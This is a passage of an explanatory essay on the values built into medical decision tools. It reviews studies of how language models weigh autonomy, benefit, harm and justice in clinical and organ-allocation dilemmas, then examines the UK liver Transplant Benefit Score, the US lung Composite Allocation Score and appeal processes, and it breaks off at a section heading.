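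The reward function used to train a language model scores its answers rather than what happens to patients. A rater comparing two answers about growth hormone might prefer the clearer or kinder one. If that answer also recommends treatment, training may strengthen the recommendation along with the tone. A few people can have a large influence in this way. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to refine InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, and raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

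A company that builds a medical product on a language model can also add standing instructions, which the model receives before each user's question. Yu and colleagues showed how much instructions can change a model's advice. They gave GPT-4 the case of the fourteen-year-old with a borderline growth hormone level and told it to answer as the treating doctor, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as the doctor, but as the insurer it gave scientifically grounded reasons for refusing to pay.

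The instructions changed the utilities but not the probabilities. Yu and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable, and it helps a doctor who wants to anticipate an insurer's objections. It is less useful to a family who don't know which role the model was given, because each answer is plausible on its own.

Leaving the role out of the prompt doesn't remove the values, since the model still has a default recommendation. One case reveals little about that default. A model that recommends growth hormone might give weight to the boy's wishes, or it might favour treatment whatever the patient wants.

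### Measuring priorities from decisions

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 cases that each have two medically reasonable options. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She may survive with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and taking her off the ventilator and keeping her comfortable.

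The test uses four principles of medical ethics. Autonomy means respecting the patient's decisions, beneficence means acting for her good, nonmaleficence means avoiding harm to her, and justice means treating people fairly, including when dividing scarce resources. For each principle, an option is tagged +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and tags. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of those they kept.

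In January 2026 the team presented every case ten times to each of 12 language models and instructed them to act as an experienced physician and recommend one option. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

The team then worked backwards from the choices to the priorities. For each principle, let D be the tag of option 1 minus the tag of option 2. If p is the proportion of answers that favour option 1, the method assumes that

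ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (weight of principle × D for that principle)

Suppose option 1 respects a patient's refusal of an operation and option 2 overrides it to protect her from harm. If each option promotes one principle and violates the other, D is +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. A decision-maker with weights of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for nonmaleficence gets a total of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and would choose option 1 about 65% of the time. The computer looks for the four weights that best fit the choices in all 50 cases.

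It then converts the weights (w) into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression over all four principles)

The team chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. This constant exaggerates differences between weights, so a weight 0.3 higher gives a share about three times as large. A share of 60% doesn't mean a principle decided 60% of the cases.

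### Consistent answers to divisive cases

Each model nearly always gave the same answer when shown the same case again, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of them. The models' answers were about as consistent on those cases as on the others. Without the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended an option.

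The study compares ten answers from one model with answers from 25 different people. A single physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times, but the study did not test this.

This consistency is hard to see in the written answers. On average, they covered about 86% of the principles on both sides before giving a recommendation, so a patient could easily think the decision had been close. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the cases, fewer than 9% of recommendations changed, compared with 23% when they reversed a detail that bore on values, such as which treatment the patient preferred. They take this as evidence that the models respond more to values than to wording, but roughly three-quarters of recommendations stayed the same after a reversal. Some reversals concerned harm or fairness rather than the patient's wishes, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model disregards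 those wishes.

The fitted shares differ widely between models:

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% |
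| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The team measured how far each model's shares were from the physicians' pooled shares, and did the same for each individual physician. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, all gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tested later, was just inside the range.

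A model can be close to physicians overall and still differ from them in the way that matters most to a patient. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any individual physician, where the lowest was 16.7%. Three of those six, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.0%), still count as within the physicians' range on overall distance.

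The range is also too wide, because each physician answered each case only once and chance makes the individual profiles look more varied than they are. Under a second statistical method that reduces this effect, four more models probably lie outside the range.

The shares are rough because they depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. With the new tags, six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models by closeness to the physicians was more stable. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and their priorities may differ from those of patients. OpenAI provided part of the funding.

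### One adviser for many patients

Even a model that resembles an ordinary physician can reduce the variety of advice a population receives. Suppose physicians split evenly between two options for a case, and each option suits the values of half the patients. A patient who sees one physician at random has an even chance of hearing the recommendation that suits her. If every patient instead consults a model that always recommends the first option, half still get advice that suits them, so the model does no worse by this measure.

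If patients who received unsuitable advice from one physician get a second opinion from another, half of them will hear the option that suits them, which raises the share of all patients who have heard it to 75%. If patients ask the model again, the share stays at 50%. The patients who receive unsuitable advice from the model are also always those whose values differ from the model's, whereas with physicians it is partly a matter of luck. A physician who asks about a patient's values before giving advice can do better than either the model or a physician who doesn't ask.

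Consulting a different model may help less than consulting a different physician. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between models and physicians in how varied their profiles were, but on the actual cases, pairs of models agreed 60% to 92% of the time, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. A hospital could show doctors the answers of several models, but someone would have to make value judgements about which models to include and how to combine their answers.

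### When the patient states her values

A model's default would matter less if its advice changed when a patient explained what she wanted. Basu (2026) tested whether it does in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two cases based on care notes about Medicaid patients. One patient was on chemotherapy for cancer and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case either a statement of the patient's values or a note that the patient had stated none. The 12 statements expressed opposite views on six subjects, including risk, cost, and quality versus length of life.

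Four models answered all 13 versions of both cases, which makes 104 trials. Each model also rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

| Model | Rating with no stated values | Average shift, in points | Shift as share of the 4-point range | Shifted in expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 100% |
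| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any. Basu argues that this can reassure doctors and patients even when the recommendation has hardly changed. However, he describes shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The ratings span 4 points, so the correct figures are about 13% and 27%. Dividing by 4 twice would produce Basu's figures.

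Even the corrected percentages are hard to interpret. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, so a request for gentler care can shift it by at most 25% of the range. It is also unclear how far the advice should move. If chest discomfort calls for urgent tests, most patients will want them whatever their general attitude to treatment. It is more worrying when the advice shifts in the wrong direction, or doesn't shift where Basu expected it to. This happened with Gemini 3 Pro in 37.5% of the comparisons that had an expected direction.

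The most and least aggressive defaults differed by 1.5 points, which was larger than any model's average response to the patient's values. In this small test, the choice of model could therefore affect the advice more than the patient's values did.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of the patient, using only the heart case. Two of them increased the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five (50% to 62.5%) of the eight statements that had an expected direction. One asked the model to score each treatment on several criteria, and the other asked it to disclose its default values. Asking the model to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average shift. None of these differences was statistically significant.

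The study is a pilot with two cases, and each model was tested once on each version. No clinician checked the ratings, so a model's score could have changed without a change in the treatment it recommended, or the reverse. The figures are too uncertain to rank the four models, but they give a reason not to accept a phrase such as "considering your preference for comfort" as evidence that the preference affected the advice.

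### Organs, expensive treatments and triage

When patients compete for the same resource, a model could favour the choice that produces the most total benefit. Studies of allocation have found some signs of this, but no rule that models follow consistently.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to the public. In each, two patients needed the one available kidney. In the cases that divided people most, the models leaned more towards total benefit than people did, giving more weight to the expected years of life gained and less to time spent waiting.

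Some models chose between patients based on one characteristic, regardless of the others. Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who rarely drank. That rule would give a kidney to a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has skin cancer in remission over an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily, which is unlikely to maximise years of life. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they had the option, although people often did.

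More training can change these priorities. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Qwen 3 14B improved the most, from predicting 58% of these people's further decisions to 77%. A simple decision tree did about as well. However, the training moves a model towards the choices of a group, and showing a model a few of one person's decisions did not recover that person's preferences. A model therefore may not reliably predict the wishes of a patient who can't speak.

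Newer models behaved differently in a problem about blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, and most of the rest chose at random. Most of the models chose at random nearly every time. Models favoured the patient without the habit in 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it.

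On average, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.42 given by people. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

This does not contradict the earlier kidney study. Hosseini and colleagues made the patients identical apart from the behaviour and equalised its medical effects, so neither choice would produce more benefit. A model that maximised total benefit could therefore choose at random. The experiment shows how models treat blame when benefits are equal, but not how much benefit they would sacrifice for fairness. A gap between models and the public does not show that the models are wrong, since there is no consensus that patients should lose priority for their habits.

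In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) posed 208 dilemmas about rare diseases to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle when that principle was available. The researchers divided justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit, and concluded that the models mainly favoured distributing resources equally.

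Their definition of equality makes this conclusion less clear. It covers whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A refusal may therefore reflect the therapy's opportunity cost, which has more to do with total benefit than with equal shares. The separate category for overall benefit was narrower, with examples such as denying a drug trial place to a patient unlikely to finish the trial.

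Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' choices varied with who was making the decision. In the OpenAI models they analysed, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. But the researchers compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within one case. Nearly all the cases about justice were committee cases, so the models may have chosen autonomy less often there because the alternative was justice. The growth-hormone demonstration avoids this problem by holding the facts fixed, but it involves only one patient.

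The results also depend heavily on which dilemmas researchers choose. Justice came first for all 11 models in the rare-disease study, but for only three of the 12 models in VALUEPRISM.

Evidence on triage is more limited. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment in which Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and one of Yu's co-authors, compared GPT-4, Gemini and Claude with his own judgement on 200 pairs of simulated patients. For each pair he decided whom to see first, whom to defer and whom to send to the emergency room. The models agreed with him on straightforward pairs but much less when both patients had urgent needs. Giving the models examples of his decisions made GPT-4 agree with him more and Claude less. Because the experiment measured only agreement with one expert, it can't show whether any model maximised total benefit.

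These problems are all invented or simplified. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), which also uses hypothetical cases, explicitly declines to endorse language models for real medical decisions.

### "Values In the Model" labels

One remedy, proposed by the RAISE symposium on responsible AI in health care, is to publish a model's priorities in "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. According to Basu, the labels would separate allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and the business model behind the tool, from individual-care values, such as attitudes to risk and quality of life. This would help a patient tell whether a recommendation against treatment is based on what is good for her or on other people's claims.

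Basu offers his ratings of default aggressiveness as a prototype for the label's contents, and his results show that one number per model would not be enough. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case, so its average of 3.5 would be wrong for both. With only one case in each field, even the separate scores may reflect the particular case more than the field.

A label would also go out of date quickly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share for autonomy roughly doubled, the share for justice fell by more than half, and the usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 VALUEPRISM cases. Labels would need to cover the finished product as well as the underlying model, because a company's instructions can change the advice even if the model stays the same.

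Even an accurate, current label would describe only a tendency across many cases. A patient deciding whether to have an operation can't convert "autonomy 12%" into a treatment threshold or a utility weight for life with a colostomy. She can't tell from the label whether the model used her values in this decision, or whether different values would have changed its recommendation. Two models can have different profiles and still recommend the same treatment to her.

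To learn more about her decision, a patient or her doctor could put her case to the model several times, changing only the statement of what she values. If the recommendation stays the same whether she says she would accept almost any burden to live longer or hardly any, one option may be better for nearly everyone in her condition, or the model may be giving her values too little weight. Her doctor would need the probabilities of the outcomes to tell which.

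## Dividing scarce organs by predicted benefit

There are too few donor livers for everyone who needs one, so someone has to compare patients' claims. In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, does this. Since March 2018 it has ranked many patients by a computer score that estimates how much longer each would live with a particular liver than without one. The aim is to maximise total benefit across the waiting list.

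### Need, survival and benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals for sharing out livers. A health service could give each liver to the patient most likely to die soon without it (need), to the patient likely to live longest after the operation (survival after transplant), or to the patient who would gain the most extra life (transplant benefit). In an invented example, with average years of life over the next five, each goal picks a different person:

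| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Y | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Z | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

X has the greatest need, Z would live longest after the operation, and Y would gain the most.

Ranking by need keeps deaths on the waiting list low, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die soon without a transplant. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, note that most countries have traditionally ranked patients by need, using a score called MELD that estimates how soon a patient will die. But the sickest patients may not live long after a transplant. Ranking by survival after transplant gains the most years of life from each liver, but it leaves the sickest to wait, and doctors find that survival hard to forecast. Ranking by benefit is a compromise that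 needs both forecasts. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how long a patient who had a transplant would have lived without one, or how long a patient who went without would have lived with one.

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in November 2013 to find the organ allocation rule that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended allocating organs by predicted benefit.

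### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that the score uses. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood tests, kidney support, earlier abdominal surgery and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

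NHSBT's statisticians fitted two kinds of model to past records. M1 predicts survival on the waiting list and M2 predicts survival after a transplant. Each starts from a baseline curve, which gives the proportion of typical patients still alive after each day, and adjusts it for the individual:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S(t) is the patient's chance of being alive after t days, S₀(t) is that chance for a typical patient, the x's are the patient's characteristics, and the b's are their estimated weights. If 80% of typical patients are alive after a year and a patient's characteristics double her risk, her chance of being alive after a year is 0.80², or 64%.

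Adding up these daily chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive, which can't exceed 1,826. The score is a subtraction:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Each patient's score changes from one donor to the next, because M2 includes facts about the donor. For each liver, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) ranks the eligible patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's, subject to rules on blood group. It offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, and her hospital can accept it only for her. NHSBT's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that hospitals must keep sending in patients' latest results. If a patient's condition has worsened since her last update, she may rank too low.

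Many patients never enter this ranking. NHSBT first offers a liver to super-urgent patients, most of whom have sudden liver failure. It then offers the liver to a few other priority groups, such as children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma and people who also need a heart or lungs. If surgeons can split the liver, children and small adults get priority for the left part, even when an adult needs the whole organ.

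The computer then randomly chooses which of two lists the liver goes to. It has a 90% chance of choosing the patients ranked by the score and a 10% chance of choosing patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching or repeated infections of the bile ducts, whom NHSBT ranks by waiting time. These conditions can ruin a patient's life but are unlikely to kill them within five years, so a score that counts only survival would probably rank these patients near the bottom.

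The score also applies only to donors confirmed brain-dead. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offers the liver to a nearby transplant centre, and the doctors there choose the recipient. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, UK surgeons transplanted 6,623 livers from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Patients individually selected by the score received 2,389 of them, about 36%.

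### The five-year window

The choice of five years can matter more than any of the medical inputs. Consider a younger and an older patient, both invented:

| Average years of life | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Next five years, without | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.8** | **1.6** |
| Whole lifetime, with transplant | 32 | 13 |
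| Whole lifetime, without | 9 | 4 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **23** | **9** |

With the same medical facts, measuring benefit over five years puts the older patient first, while measuring it over a lifetime puts the younger one first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years from transplanted livers as one of the scheme's aims. In this case, the scheme would give up 14 life-years by ranking the older patient first.

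The reversal happens because the calculation counts only the first five years of survival, which leaves out a young patient's main advantage, the decades she could live after that. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues made this criticism in a 2024 essay, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Most recipients survive for most of the five years, so M2 differs little between them, and the ranking depends mainly on who would die soonest without a transplant.

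Data from Edinburgh support the criticism. Researchers applied the score's survival predictions to 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002. Patients aged 60 and over were no more ill than those aged 25 to 49 on three standard measures of severity, yet their median score was almost twice as high:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
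|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 598 days in the first row and by only 26 in the second. A patient normally needs at least 49 points on UKELD, the British measure of severity, to join the waiting list. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, whereas many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60. The study used real ages and blood results but synthetic data for other inputs, so it shows how the formula treats typical patients but doesn't measure how many young people lost a liver because of it.

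Older people may well die sooner from equally severe liver disease, but the gap between 263 and 861 days is very large, and the records behind M1 could exaggerate it. If surgeons used to operate quickly on the sickest young patients, few of those patients would have died waiting, and a model fitted to the records could underestimate their risk of dying without a transplant.

There are still good reasons for a short window. Records of outcomes 20 years after a transplant reflect the surgery and drugs of 20 years ago. A lifetime count would also put most 30-year-olds ahead of most 65-year-olds, which many people would consider unfair to the old. Discounting later years instead of ignoring them would not avoid this, since at 3.5% a year the younger patient in the example would still lead by roughly 11 years to 7. The short window also helped older patients, because death rates on the waiting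 list became roughly equal across ages after the scheme began. People who think each patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait will see this as a success, though those who think the young should have a chance to grow old may see it as a mistake.

### Deaths on the waiting list

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the scheme. It reports a simulation of who would have received each liver under M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score, using patients whose records were not used to build the models. The combined score did best, judged by deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

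They then compared real patients before and after 2018. In the new scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival from the date of joining the list rose, both by more than chance would plausibly explain. Survival after transplant did not get worse. However, NHSBT had changed both how it ranked patients and where it offered livers. Before 2018 it offered most livers to the centre in whose zone the donor had died, and the new scheme offers them across the whole country. National sharing might have prevented some of the deaths even with a ranking by need, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new ranking. The team also included people who had helped to design and run the scheme.

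Later monitoring is less encouraging. In NHS Blood and Transplant's review of October 2025, the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% across the scheme's years, compared with 10% to 11% before it. At least one year was no better than under the old system. Of those who joined in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year, near the bottom of the scheme's range of 59% to 74%. The early fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence of how the score performs now. These raw percentages don't show that the score has stopped working, because the pandemic and the supply of donors also affected them.

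Another point in the scheme's favour is that its rule is written down, so the Edinburgh researchers could test it on 1,808 patients. Nobody could have tested the private judgement of seven transplant teams this way, and that judgement may have had its own biases. The monitoring reports also disclose an untested software change that altered which patients appeared in the rankings for eight days in September 2019, and new estimates for the models in October 2022. At least one of the weights reflects a committee's decision rather than the data. In May 2023, after committee discussions, NHSBT set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although it was statistically significant.

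Patients have not found the formula open enough. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHSBT to share it in a form that patients and the public could understand.

### Quality of life and the planned revision

The score counts a day in constant pain and a day in good health as equal. For someone with a long-standing disability this is a protection, since her added years count in full. For someone whose liver disease causes more suffering than danger, it is a serious disadvantage. In another invented case, one patient has severe itching and repeated infections, and the other has few symptoms but a liver that is failing faster:

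| | Severe symptoms | Few symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 4.0 years at 0.4 | 3.0 years at 0.7 |
| With a transplant | 4.5 years at 0.8 | 4.4 years at 0.8 |
| Gain in years | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gain in QALYs | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The British score would give the second patient priority, while a count of QALYs would favour the first. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, is concerned about patients like the first. The disease scars the bile ducts and often appears in young adults, so the five-year window also disadvantages them. Some patients describe their time on the waiting list as "years lost".

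Quality weights would bring back the disability objection. If an unrelated disability kept the second patient's weight at 0.6 with or without the transplant, her gain would fall from 1.4 QALYs to 0.84. NHSBT could avoid this by counting severe symptoms as a form of need, which would raise a patient's priority without reducing the value of anyone's later years. But it would then have to rely largely on what patients say about their symptoms, which would again give them a reason to exaggerate.

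NHSBT has reviewed the scheme, and the draft report proposed large changes, judging by *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply of September 2025. The draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, though it acknowledged that no validated quality-of-life measure exists for this purpose. It also recommended that the score should stop using unadjusted age, that patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and that a public tool should let people calculate scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead implementation. Progress may be slow, since PSC Support complains that NHSBT left some earlier agreed changes undone for more than five years.

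The recommendation about age matters as much as the recommendation to rank patients by need. In the Edinburgh figures, nearly all of the older patients' advantage came from the prediction of survival without a transplant (M1), which is a measure of need. If NHSBT dropped M2 and ranked patients by M1 alone, and M1 still included age, older patients would keep almost all of that advantage.

### Weighted goals in the American lung score

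American lung allocation began using a statistical prediction of transplant benefit in 2005, before the British scheme that Allen and colleagues believed was the first to offer organs this way. The old lung score gave extra weight to urgency. It was each patient's expected days alive in the first year after a transplant minus twice the expected days alive in the next year without one.

In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the American rules, replaced it with the Composite Allocation Score. This adds up points for several goals, and the maximum for each goal is its weight:

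| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency (risk of death within a year without a transplant) | 25 |
| Survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Difficulty of finding a match (blood group, antibodies, height) | 15 |
| Patient is under 18 | 20 |
| Patient was once a living organ donor | 5 |
| Efficient travel and placement of the lungs | 10 |

Suppose an adult gets 15 points for urgency, 17 for survival, 5 for matching and 8 for travel, for a total of 45. A child gets 8, 20, 5 and 4 on the same factors, plus 20 for being a child, for a total of 57. Without the points for age, the child would have 37 and the adult would come first. Because the points for each factor are listed separately, anyone who objects to the ranking can say which number they would change.

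As with the British score, such a table can still mislead people who don't know the time window behind each weight. Urgency and later survival both carry 25 points, but urgency covers one year and later survival covers five. If both scales were straight lines, an expected month of life lost during the year without a transplant would be worth 25/12, or about 2.1 points, and a month gained afterwards would be worth 25/60, or about 0.4. A month on the waiting list would therefore count five times as much. The real urgency scale is curved, so the ratio varies between patients.

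British heart allocation has also recently moved towards prioritising the young. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported in December that NHSBT would give children much higher priority for hearts from adult donors. The old rules had placed children behind adults for these hearts, and they waited five times as long. NHSBT acted under pressure from doctors and families, whereas the adults who will now wait longer cannot know who they are.

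### Where the weights came from

To choose the lung weights, the American network began with an exercise open to patients, families, clinicians and others. Participants compared the goals two at a time and said which mattered more and by how much. This method, the analytic hierarchy process, converts their ratios into weights. For example, someone who considers urgency and later survival equally important, and each three times as important as efficiency, gives weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The method can also detect inconsistent answers. Someone who rates one goal twice as important as a second, and the second three times as important as a third, should rate the first six times as important as the third, so a rating of two would be inconsistent.

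The network's lung committee simulated how different weights would affect deaths, children and the distance lungs travel, then chose a set and put it out for public comment, rather than simply adopting the average answer. It needed the simulations because people find it hard to foresee what a weight will do. Even so, within months of the launch the network found that patients with blood group O were receiving too few lungs, and it increased their points.

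Asking people for their priorities also assumes that they would give much the same answers next week. Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In ten sessions over two weeks, they asked the same people the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, changing only the order. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues questioned more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found changes in 6% to 20% of answers. For several participants, the weights that best explained their choices also shifted significantly between sessions.

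Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for a tool that tries to copy one person's judgement than for a national score. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour patient 1, 40 favour patient 2, and everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. The survey will then show 51 + 6 = 57 votes for patient 1, which is still a majority, though smaller than the true one. But if people's answers shift in the same direction, perhaps after a news story about a child, the errors no longer cancel. Two patients at the top of a list may also be separated by a fraction of a point, so a small error in a weight can determine which of them gets the organ.

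### Listing, appeals and exceptions

Before any score applies, a transplant team has to put the patient on the list. UK guidelines require her to have a more than 50% chance of surviving for five years after the operation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2025) also asks teams to predict behaviour. Patients who still inject drugs cannot be listed. If a patient has a history of harmful drinking, the team looks for signs that she may relapse, such as a short period of abstinence or a lack of social support, but no single sign is decisive. The patient's own values appear only in the rule on past paracetamol overdoses. An overdose counts against her only if the team has good reason to expect that she will return to behaviour that would destroy the new liver, or that she will have "a quality of life unacceptable to the patient".

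Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues argue that predicted behaviour could also affect a patient's place in the ranking, since a liver is lost whether it fails because the patient missed her medication or because her body rejected it. In their online survey of 172 British adults, 69.8% accepted giving a patient lower priority because she was likely to miss her medication, and 91.9% accepted it when the prediction didn't involve behaviour. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that some people care about the reason for a poor prediction as well as the prediction itself. The argument from total benefit doesn't make that distinction. But a patient can change her behaviour, and if she dies waiting for a liver, she can't show that the prediction was wrong.

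A patient who doesn't meet the listing rules can ask her centre to apply to the National Appeals Panel. Each of the seven transplant centres except the applicant has one vote, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. The panel can consider poor quality of life as well as the risk of death. Between 2011 and 2020 it received 149 appeals and approved 128, and 95 adults and nine children received transplants. Of the adults, 90% were alive after five years. That compares well with ordinary recipients, but these adults had a median age of only 39.

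Approval puts a patient on the list but does not raise her rank. In the American system, according to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, a transplant programme that thinks a patient's MELD score understates her urgency can ask a national board for a higher "exception" score to move her up the list. Exceptions can correct errors in the score, because no formula includes everything a doctor can see, but they also favour patients whose doctors are persistent and know how to write a request.

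Of the 104 livers that British patients received after successful appeals, all but one came from deceased donors and would otherwise have been available to somebody else. The panel can see how ill the appealing patient is, and her doctor and often her family argue for her, while the person who loses the liver doesn't know that an appeal took place. Suppose an exception moves a woman ahead of a man who would have gained 1.4 years, and he has an 80% chance of getting another liver in time. His own expected loss would be 0.2 × 1.4, or 0.28 years, but the second liver would have gone to a third patient, who now waits for another, and so on until someone dies or becomes too ill for surgery. An exception therefore deprives somebody on the list of roughly one transplant, and the panel should weigh that loss. If it considers only whether the patient deserves a liver, it will almost always approve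 the appeal. An exception may still be justified if the formula has badly misjudged her.

Turning down a liver is different, because the organ passes to the next patient. The surgeon and patient must compare the liver on offer with the chance of a better one. If this liver would give her 4.2 of the next five years and a better one would give her 4.5, waiting makes sense only when her risk of dying before the better one arrives is below 1 − 4.2/4.5, or about 7%, leaving aside the time spent waiting. A patient whose symptoms are hard to bear might accept the first liver even if her risk of dying while waiting were much lower than that, so her own values can determine the decision.

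Refusals are common. Half the patients who received named offers had two or more, and one had 34. Refusals can also harm other patients, since a centre has 45 minutes to answer each offer and a donated liver doesn't keep for long. NHSBT sent 2,006 livers from brain-dead donors to a fast-track scheme open to any interested centre after everyone in the ordinary sequence had refused them. Surgeons transplanted 777. Many of the others were probably unfit for anyone, but some may have been good enough for a patient further down the list who wasn't reached in time.

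## Proxies for benefit in triage, care programmes and insurance coverage

The British liver score is designed to predict how long patients live, which is also what it is meant to increase. Many other allocation tools predict something easier to find in the records and use it as a proxy for need or benefit. A hospital short of ventilators may use a score for organ failure, a care programme may use a patient's predicted medical bills for the next year, and an insurer may use the number of days that similar patients spent in a nursing facility. A tool can predict its proxy accurately and still pass over the people who would gain most from care. Designers can correct that by choosing a better proxy, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks benefit is the wrong basis for dividing care.

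### Organ failure scores in the pandemic

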